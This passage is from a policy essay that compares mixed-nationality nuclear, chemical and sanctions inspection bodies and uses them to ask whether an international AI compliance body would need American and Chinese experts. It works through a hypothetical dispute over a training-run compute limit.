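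The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, defended the plan by arguing that neutral men "do not and cannot exist", as his government put it in a memorandum presented at the Vienna summit in June 1961. He told President Kennedy much the same in person and called control under such conditions a form of espionage, according to Kennedy's account in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Menzies, the prime minister of Australia, a US ally, pointed out in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that Tsarapkin had taken a different view in January 1960.

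Time's *The Three Horses* traces the change to the UN operation in the Congo, where Khrushchev believed Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had outmanoeuvred the Soviet Union. In September 1960 Khrushchev demanded that three secretaries replace Hammarskjöld, and Soviet diplomats then raised the idea in other talks.

Khrushchev was right that an official from a neutral country may favour one side, as some international judges seem to, but giving every side a veto does not solve that problem. In the earlier worked example, a neutral expert was most useful when the rivals' experts disagreed, and the Soviet plan would have left the neutral administrator powerless then.

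The United States offered another remedy on 30 August 1961, proposing that any seven of the commission's eleven members could dismiss the administrator. Either side could then remove him if all three uncommitted countries voted with it. The Americans also proposed that half of each inspection team on Soviet, American or British territory could come from uncommitted countries. The other half, including the leader, would come from the opposing side.

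Nobody discussed these ideas, because that evening the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing. Jacobson and Stein believe its preparations must have been well under way by March, so the demand for three administrators may have been meant to block the talks. They also note that the Soviets had distrusted a strong administrator throughout the negotiations.

The 1963 treaty between the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which had caused most of the disagreement over verification, and it needed no international inspectors.

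### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina let each other's experts inspect their nuclear facilities. Both had secret uranium enrichment programmes under military rule, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. Relations improved after both returned to civilian government in the 1980s, and in July 1991 they promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. To check this, they set up a joint agency, ABACC, which listed 98 inspectors on its website in 2026.

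Argentina and Brazil supply the inspectors for their joint nuclear inspection agency, and most of these inspectors have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear institutions. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's plants. They compare a plant's records with the nuclear material on site, take samples, and check cameras and seals. The agency's staff evaluate the results and report to a commission with two members from each country. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it.

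ABACC trains its inspectors for this exchange. In August 2025, it taught twelve Brazilian inspectors about the surveillance systems used in Argentine plants. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a workshop on inspecting fuel fabrication plants in both countries. An inspector who makes unreasonable demands in the neighbour's plants can expect the neighbour's inspectors to do the same in her country's plants, and if she overlooks something, her own country bears the risk.

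The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the same plants as ABACC, the joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, under a four-way agreement. It reaches its own conclusions, so outsiders need not worry that the two neighbours are covering for each other. In December 2025, six inspectors from each agency trained together at Brazil's enrichment plant in Resende (ABACC, 2025). ABACC was still promoting its model in August 2026, when one of its Argentine officers spoke at a conference of nuclear specialists in Texas (ABACC, 2026).

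Brazil and Argentina were already reconciling when they created the agency, so its record is better evidence that mutual inspection can preserve trust than that it can create trust. The agency has also never had to announce that either country was building a nuclear weapon.

### The right to refuse an inspector

Most states do not have to admit an inspector from a rival. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s, the agency tells a state the name, qualifications and nationality of each inspector it proposes. The state has thirty days to accept or refuse, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. The agency must then propose someone else, but if repeated refusals impede inspections, its director general can refer the matter to the board of governors.

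In September 2023, Iran used its right to refuse inspectors to exclude several experienced ones from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said they made up about a third of the agency's core group of experts on Iran. The rules allowed each refusal, but together the refusals removed people who knew the enrichment plants well, and replacements need time to learn what looks unusual in a particular building.

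Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the secretariat sends each state a list of inspectors, and a state accepts everyone on it unless it objects in writing within thirty days. A state may object to someone later, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team once the secretariat has given notice of that inspection. The director general can refer excessive refusals to the Executive Council, where Russia has had no vote since it lost elections for a seat.

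The convention also allows a state to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, and no citizen of either state may join the team. This rule is the reverse of the Brazilian-Argentine arrangement. The difference makes sense because routine visits between Brazil and Argentina go both ways, whereas a challenge inspection starts with an accusation that an inspector from the accusing state would have an obvious reason to prove.

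North Korea has gone much further and has admitted no IAEA inspectors since 2009. The IAEA still monitors the country from outside. In April 2026 Grossi estimated that North Korea had "a few dozen" nuclear warheads, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the UN Security Council.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

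After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. The Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to make sure that Iraq did so. UNSCOM's experts inspected the sites and drafted the reports, and the Council decided how to respond. Governments lent many of these experts to the UN and went on paying them. This arrangement gave UNSCOM people who had built such weapons at home, but it also meant that an inspector's career depended on a government with its own interest in Iraq.

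In November 1997 Iraq expelled the American inspectors. UNSCOM withdrew most of the others rather than let Iraq choose its inspectors. The teams returned a week later after Russian mediation. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of spying for years, so the reports made its other complaints easier to believe.

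UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its staff had to be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government, and had to come from as many parts of the world as possible. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, welcomed tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them anything in return.

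After the change, a former weapons engineer might still feel loyal to her country or hope to work for it again, but its government could no longer recall her or stop her pay, and she had less reason to report to it privately. Iraq admitted the new inspectors in November 2002, but the new staffing rules may have had little effect on its decision, since it also faced the threat of an American invasion.

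The rules also gave the inspectors no say in the response. Blix was still asking for more time when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007.

### The panel on North Korea

UN sanctions restrict North Korea's trade to curb its nuclear and missile programmes. In 2009 the Security Council created a panel of experts to report on how well states were applying the sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the UN secretary-general appointed the panel's eight members. Five came from the Council's permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The remaining three came from Japan, South Korea and one other country.

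The experts' main job was to draft factual reports. They analysed information from governments, described violations and suggested people and companies for sanctions. A committee of all fifteen Security Council members decided whether to act on their suggestions. The experts tried to agree on each text, which gave the Russian and Chinese experts influence over it. In 2018 the American ambassador to the UN accused Russia of pressing the panel to rewrite a report that implicated Russians.

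The panel still reported twice a year. It published its last report in March 2024, and *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an analysis on 38 North, a website about North Korea, called it thorough and full of vital information. The panel had also said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia (Bottollier-Depois, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*, 2024).

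The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, which required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (Radio Free Asia, 2024). On 28 March, thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that the sanctions were "detached from reality" and that Western nations were trying to "strangle" North Korea (Associated Press, 2024). But the veto ended only the monitoring and left the sanctions in force. The investigation into arms transfers probably played a part in Russia's decision.

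In October 2024 eleven countries formed their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) lists its members as the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which the UN panel had been investigating when Russia ended the panel's work. The team accused Russia of undermining rules that Russia had once upheld, a statement that a Russian expert would probably not have signed.

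The second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean hackers and IT workers. It drew on information from governments, private companies and public sources. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) described it as one of the most comprehensive accounts of the subject. The team was evidently able to produce detailed work without Russian or Chinese members.

Some Security Council members apparently feel the team lacks the authority of a body the Council itself set up. Security Council Report suggests that the team could become more credible by admitting more countries and explaining more of how it works. North Korea has called the team's activities "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). It would probably criticize any monitors, but it could not have called a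 UN panel irrelevant to the UN.

At the start of August 2026, the Council committee that oversees the sanctions still had no chair for the year, because Council members could not agree on how to share out such posts.

### Do mixed bodies only deadlock?

Most of these bodies produced results even though they included experts from rival states. The table compares them on three conditions that might explain why some did better than others.

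| Body | Same obligations for both sides? | Who could block what? | Agreed method of measurement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva scientists, 1958 | Yes, under the planned test ban | Either side could reject the report | Mostly, after comparing data | A unanimous report |
| Working group, 1959 | Yes, under the planned test ban | Either side could reject the report | No | Separate statements |
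| Three administrators, 1961 | Yes, under the planned test ban | Any administrator could block any action | In part | Never set up |
| ABACC | Yes | Either government could stop cooperating | Yes | Still inspecting in 2026 |
| UN panel on North Korea | No | Any permanent Council member could block its renewal | No single method | Reports until 2024 |

Between the scientists' agreement in 1958 and their failure to agree in 1959, the data changed, and so did what the Soviet Union stood to lose by accepting them. Equal obligations and the veto cannot explain the different outcomes, because in both years the planned ban would have bound both sides equally and either side could reject the report. An agreed method of measurement seems to help, but governments may also find it easier to agree on a method when they do not mind the likely result.

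Equal obligations probably matter more for inspections than for reports. Brazil and Argentina admit each other's inspectors because each gets the same access in return. Russia got no such benefit from the panel on North Korea, which could expose Russia if it failed in its duty to help enforce the sanctions. The panel still produced reports for almost fifteen years without equal obligations or a single method of measurement, so neither was essential to drafting them.

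These five cases suggest that the harm a veto does depends on what it blocks. When the scientists failed to agree in 1959, each delegation published its reasons, so outsiders could compare them. They would have had no evidence to compare if one of Khrushchev's three administrators had blocked an inspection. Five cases is a small sample, however, and historians may have paid more attention to dramatic quarrels than to joint bodies that worked quietly.

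The panel on North Korea might have survived if the Security Council had created it without an end date. Russia would then have needed nine votes to abolish it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the attempt. Russia could still have delayed the appointment of new experts or disputed their budget, but it would have had to do so every year, and the remaining experts could have kept reporting.

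## Whether an AI compliance body would need experts from rival states

The scientists who met at Geneva in 1958 were designing checks for a test ban that did not exist yet, and people who study AI agreements are in a similar position. As of early December 2026, no international agreement on AI appears to have a compliance committee or any other body that can find a government in breach. But several scientific panels advise governments on AI, and researchers have drafted agreements much stricter than the existing ones.

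### Promises and panels in December 2026

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers. President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

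In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side explained how this would work. A compliance committee would have little to do under promises this vague, because they set no clear standard for judging conduct.

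The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has membership rules like those of some compliance committees. Its 40 members serve "in their personal capacity" for three years. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The General Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The terms allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and require members to disclose conflicts of interest. The nominees included two Americans, two Germans, and one person each from Russia, Iran and Israel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel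 on AI*.

The United States objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations record. The Assembly has 193 members, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), so 72 did not vote.

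The panel writes an annual report on what existing research shows about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It does not examine whether governments have kept their promises, but its work is still politically delicate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that governments want advice that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to give credible advice. A compliance body would find it harder to meet both needs, because it would be accusing someone of breaking the rules.

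The European Union separates its experts from its member states' representatives. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, each member state has one representative on an AI Board. The European Commission selects a separate scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies, take no instructions and publish a declaration of their interests. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office when a widely used model seems to pose a serious risk. Its members are somewhat like fact-finders, but they examine companies rather than governments, and the Commission decides what to do.

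The International AI Safety Report, a survey of research led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. For the first edition, in January 2025, the nominating governments included the United States and China. Panel members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide on the content. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, by contrast, has parties report to a conference made up of government representatives. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it is carrying out the convention. The convention creates no expert committee to examine the reports first.

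### Who would do the checking in the draft agreements

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty with commentary. The treaty would limit *training runs*, the long computations that turn data into a working AI model. No run could use more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations, and any run above a hundredth of that would need permission.

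Inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", on site at the training facility, would both have to give written permission. Either could refuse or demand changes, even if the facility were in France. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers in every member country, and the two governments would place auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research.

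The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the team. The inspection also needs the consent of an Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China and would decide by consensus. The council would also determine whether a state had violated the treaty, so on a plain reading either country could block a finding against itself.

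If one government blocked a finding, the other might still feel entitled to act alone. The draft gives both governments all the evidence that the treaty's technical staff collect, so that each can reach its own conclusion. It also lets any party take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, including military strikes on its computers. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for answering accusations in the hope that governments will wait for the council to rule, but the council may be unable to rule if its two governments are accusing each other.

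The articles on inspectors include no required qualifications, no conflict-of-interest rule and no waiting period for people who come from AI companies. Since the inspectors represent governments, the drafters may have assumed that each government would choose sensibly. They left many other details to annexes that negotiators would write later.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford University distinguish inspectors, who check buildings and equipment, from assessors, who judge computer code, data and finished models. They suggest that assessors could work in a data centre on neutral territory that both sides have inspected. An assessor would see only the material that the state under review had agreed to show, and would send out only a verdict of compliant or non-compliant on each question. Afterwards she might be barred for some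 years from working for any state or leading AI company. In extreme cases she might have to live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues think this would usually be unworkable. They do not settle which countries assessors should come from or take a position on whether an international institution should employ them.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) leaves similar gaps. It concludes that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, modelled partly on the one for chemical weapons, but leaves the question of how to staff it for later work. The paper examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more parties used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4% of cases,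 about ten times as often as two-party treaties. These figures show what governments chose, which may differ from what worked.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise favours international inspection bodies, because a national authority might be lenient with its own researchers and a foreign one might overreach. It suggests an international judge could approve searches if the host country had consented to the judge's appointment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, observes that the field has yet to examine many practical questions in detail, and staffing is evidently one of them.

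On 24 November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of what the two countries could and could not verify together. Experts from both sides can evidently write a joint text on the subject, though agreeing on how verification might work is easier than agreeing on whether somebody has cheated.

### The argument for including rivals

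None of these proposals argues at length for putting American and Chinese experts on the same body, but the argument is easy to reconstruct:

1. Findings about AI need people who can read evidence from computer chips, training runs and tests of models.
2. Most of these people work in the United States or China, many of them for the companies under review.
3. A government will reject a finding against it if none of its own experts took part.
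4. Experts from rival states can take part without exposing important secrets.

Each of these claims is only partly true, and they would have to be fully true to show that an AI compliance body needs experts from both countries.

### Can machines replace expert judgement?

A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure uranium without knowing how to build a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI is different, because anyone checking what a system can do has to be as capable as the people, or systems, under inspection. A model might fail a test because it lacks a dangerous ability, because the tester prompted it badly, or because somebody trained it to fail. Looking inside the model does not yet settle which explanation is right. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that methods for examining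 a model's internals do not produce evidence that all AI experts accept.

The best objection is that negotiators can choose rules that machines can check, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but they settled for counting operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Harack and colleagues describe equipment that would record a data centre's computations in a form that nobody could secretly alter. A computer on neutral ground could then check the records against the rules without showing the records to the other side. The researchers think governments would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules for data centres this way.

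Experts would still be needed with machines of this kind, but their work would change. Under the Oxford proposal, both states examine the checking software before it runs and inspect the equipment for tampering. The experts would therefore argue before a case arises rather than during it, which is an improvement because they would not yet know whom their decisions would hurt.

Until the technology is ready, people would have to do much of the work on site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, stress that physical access to data centres can often make up for immature technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers on-site inspections possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

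A rule that limits operations requires a modest amount of expert judgement, while a rule that bans models with dangerous abilities requires a great deal.

### Could third countries supply the experts?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They started from the 2,708 contributors that six companies named in reports on their models. Three American companies (OpenAI, Google and Meta) named 2,164 of these, and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot) named the other 544. Far fewer people could lead such work. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to develop a leading model.

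These figures do not show that the expertise is all American or Chinese. Scher and colleagues counted the best-known companies, which are in those two countries, and a list of contributors does not give anyone's nationality or place of work. Google, for instance, does much of its AI research in London.

More importantly, a reviewer does not need to be one of Luan's 150, just as an auditor can find a shortfall in a bank's accounts without being able to run the bank. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 people. The chemical weapons inspectorate manages with around 100 inspectors. An AI body of that size could recruit in Canada, India, South Korea and Brazil, and train people for the job.

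Keeping experts would be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. They also estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Inspectors would therefore need constant retraining, and the training would make them more attractive to AI companies.

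Third-country experts would also lack some inside knowledge. Someone who has worked at a large American laboratory knows which records such a company normally keeps and would notice if one were missing. An outsider with the same degree might study the records she received carefully without asking for the missing ones. Former employees can supply this knowledge, but most of them probably worked in the United States or China.

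### Would a government accept a finding by outsiders?

Whether a government accepts a finding does not depend only on whether its own experts helped to make it. Two Americans were among the nominees for the UN's AI panel, but the United States still voted against appointing it. The United States objected to the panel's mandate, so adding more Americans would probably not have changed its vote. Russia also had an expert on the North Korea panel when Russia ended that panel's work.

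A weaker but more plausible claim is that other governments, companies and the public may find it harder to dismiss a finding against the United States if American experts signed it, for the same reason that the accused state's own expert was so convincing in the earlier invented example. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead suggest a neutral secretariat, arguing that its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Nobody has tested which would be more convincing in a dispute about AI. A neutral body probably has the advantage when both sides regard its staff as neutral, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1961.

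A more serious objection is that the experts might be acting on orders. A Chinese researcher who publicly contradicted Beijing could lose her career, and an American one might depend on a government contract or a security clearance. If such experts can block a finding, their governments gain a veto without having to admit they are using it. The best response is to let experts record a disagreement but not stop the others from reporting. An expert acting on orders would then at least have to give reasons, which engineers elsewhere could examine.

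A government's own experts can also study the evidence without sitting on the committee. Scher and colleagues expect both the United States and China to insist on independent analysis, so their draft passes everything on to both. A compliance body could share less, showing each government's analysts only the measurements behind a finding. The analysts could point out any errors, and if they found none, their government would have one less excuse to reject the finding. This would meet much of the demand for national experts, but it would also give a rival's analysts more information.

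### Can rivals take part without learning secrets?

Past inspectors have worked in more sensitive places than a data centre. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, machines and cables she came to check.

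The most valuable secrets in a company's training code may be ideas small enough to remember. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold. A Chinese assessor who saw an unpublished idea of that kind at an American company could remember it and take it home, as could an American assessor at a Chinese company. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be wiped.

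Fears of this kind may keep rivals out altogether. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an international AI agency of American allies more likely than one that also includes China. It cites worries about Chinese espionage, the general hostility between the United States and China, and Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports.

The single-answer system would protect secrets quite well, but if an assessor can report only "not compliant", the committee can't explain its finding, and the accused government will say that she was mistaken or biased. The less she may reveal, the more everyone has to trust her personally, which rivals are least able to do. A possible compromise is to let her report agreed measurements, such as the number of operations, while keeping the code secret. This would work for a limit on training but would be less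 useful in a dispute about what a model can do.

### Ties to AI companies

Most conflict-of-interest rules treat governments as the main source of pressure on experts, but in AI, companies may matter as much. Ahmed's investigation into the UN's AI panel found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest in September 2026, after the investigation. This is one outlet's account, and ties to a donor are weaker than ties to the company itself. But the panel only summarises research, and the same ties would matter much more on a body that could find a company's home country in breach.

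Current employees are the easiest case. An engineer at the company under review should explain its records as a witness but not help judge them. An engineer at a competing company should not judge them either, since her employer would gain if the committee restricted its rival.

Shares create the same two problems, even after an expert has left the company. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so someone who left three years ago may still have most of her savings in her former employer. Requiring her to disclose the shares would not make her impartial. She could sell them before joining the body, although shares in a private company may be hard to sell. Otherwise she would have to stay out of cases involving the company or its main competitors, which could be most of the cases.

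Waiting periods are harder to set. The Stockholm Convention's experts must declare relevant company jobs from the past four years. An AI body that excluded everyone with such a job would lose the people who understand current methods, because four years covers at least two full cycles of AI development on the estimate above. Requiring a year away from the industry, and permanently barring experts from cases about their former employers, would lose less knowledge. It would also give less protection, since a former employee may still have close friends at the company.

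The years after an expert leaves may matter more. An inspector who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. The ban that Harack and colleagues suggest would remove this incentive, but if she could otherwise earn 500,000 dollars a year in the industry, a two-year ban would cost her a million dollars, less whatever she earns elsewhere. Few people would accept that for an inspector's salary. The treaty body could pay her during the ban, which would be expensive per person but cheap compared with what companies spend on a single large model.

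The chemical weapons inspectorate limits most inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it loses experience as a result. A similar limit for AI inspectors would also force them to look for other jobs, probably in the industry they had been inspecting, so longer appointments would make more sense.

An expert's ties to a company and to a country can also reinforce each other. A Chinese expert who used to work for DeepSeek might help both her country and her former colleagues by finding against an American company, and an American who used to work for Google might do the same by finding against a Chinese one. A rule based only on nationality, or only on employment, would address just one of these ties.

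### One alleged breach under four designs

Suppose an agreement sets the same limit as Scher and colleagues' draft, a trillion trillion operations per training run, but lets companies declare their own totals. An American company trains a model for 20 days on 2,000 H100 chips, the type the draft uses as its unit of computing power. At full speed, the chips would perform 3.4 times the permitted number of operations. In practice, they are idle much of the time, until data arrives or other chips finish their work.

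The company declares that its chips averaged 25% of full speed, which would put the run at 85% of the limit. Chinese analysts estimate from the site's electricity use that the average was 40%, which would put the run at 137%. The run breaks the limit if the true average is above about 29%.

The rule is also in dispute. Before the main run, the company tested various settings in a series of short runs, which together used another 20% of the limit. The draft's definition of a training run covers large-scale searches for good settings but does not specify when to add such a search to the run that follows. If the short runs count, the company is at 105% of the limit by its own figures.

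**State representatives.** A committee of ten governments would receive two estimates of the chips' speed, and few of its diplomats could tell which was better. Under a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, the United States would have to leave the drafting to others, and China, as the accuser, probably would too. The remaining eight might believe whichever country they were closer to. They would be better placed to decide whether the short runs count, since governments wrote the rule on them. They could also agree to make no finding if the company accepts more monitoring. That might calm the dispute, but other companies would still not know how to count their short runs.

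Independent engineers from third countries, such as Canada, India, Brazil and Singapore, could probably work out the average speed if they had the chips' activity records. The calculation is not especially hard, and both governments could repeat it. The engineers' main difficulty would be knowing whether the records were complete. China might also distrust the Canadian engineer, because Canada is an American ally. The engineers would have no special authority on the short runs, because that question is about what the treaty means.

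A pair of experts, one American and one Chinese, would know better what to ask for, and a figure they agreed on would be hard to dismiss. But if both had to sign, either could block a report. They might also agree about the chips and still divide along national lines over the short runs, because no measurement could settle that question. The scientists of 1958 faced a similar problem when they had to choose how small a secret test governments could ignore.

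One design uses a mixed group of fact-finders and a separate committee. Two Americans, two Chinese and three engineers from other countries establish the facts, and any of them can attach a dissent. Suppose they conclude that the chips averaged between 26% and 28% of full speed. That would mean the main run used between 89% and 96% of the limit, so China's more serious allegation would be wrong. Adding the short runs would bring the total to between 109% and 116%. A committee of people from other countries, without company ties, then decides whether the short runs count. It might find a breach, note that the company had hidden nothing, and ask the parties to clarify the rule.

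| Design | Who works out the chips' speed? | Who decides whether the short runs count? | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State representatives | Officials, relying on other people's estimates | The same officials | They follow their alliances or make a bargain |
| Third-country experts | Engineers without inside knowledge | The same engineers | They miss records that nobody shows them |
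| Paired rival experts | One American and one Chinese | The same two people | One refuses to sign |
| Mixed fact-finders and separate committee | Americans, Chinese and others | Committee members from other countries | The company or its government withholds access |

The mixed design does best here, partly because the example contains one question of fact and one of interpretation. If the company had admitted the total, a committee of lawyers would have been enough. If the treaty had banned models with certain dangerous abilities, separating the fact-finders' work from the committee's would have been much harder, because an expert who calls an ability dangerous has already made most of the decision.

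In this case, the rival experts mainly help by knowing what evidence should exist and objecting when it is missing. The third-country engineers could do the rest, and the committee doesn't need American or Chinese members. A treaty could therefore let rival experts take part in the fact-finding without giving either government a vote on the finding.

A mixed team would also have to assemble quickly. Scher and colleagues give an accused government five days to explain itself, because AI changes quickly. A team that took three months to assemble would report on a model that millions of people might already be using. The parties would need to appoint the fact-finders before anybody made an accusation, and let governments object to names only at that stage, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its inspectors. This would also prevent either government from rejecting an engineer because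 of what she might find.
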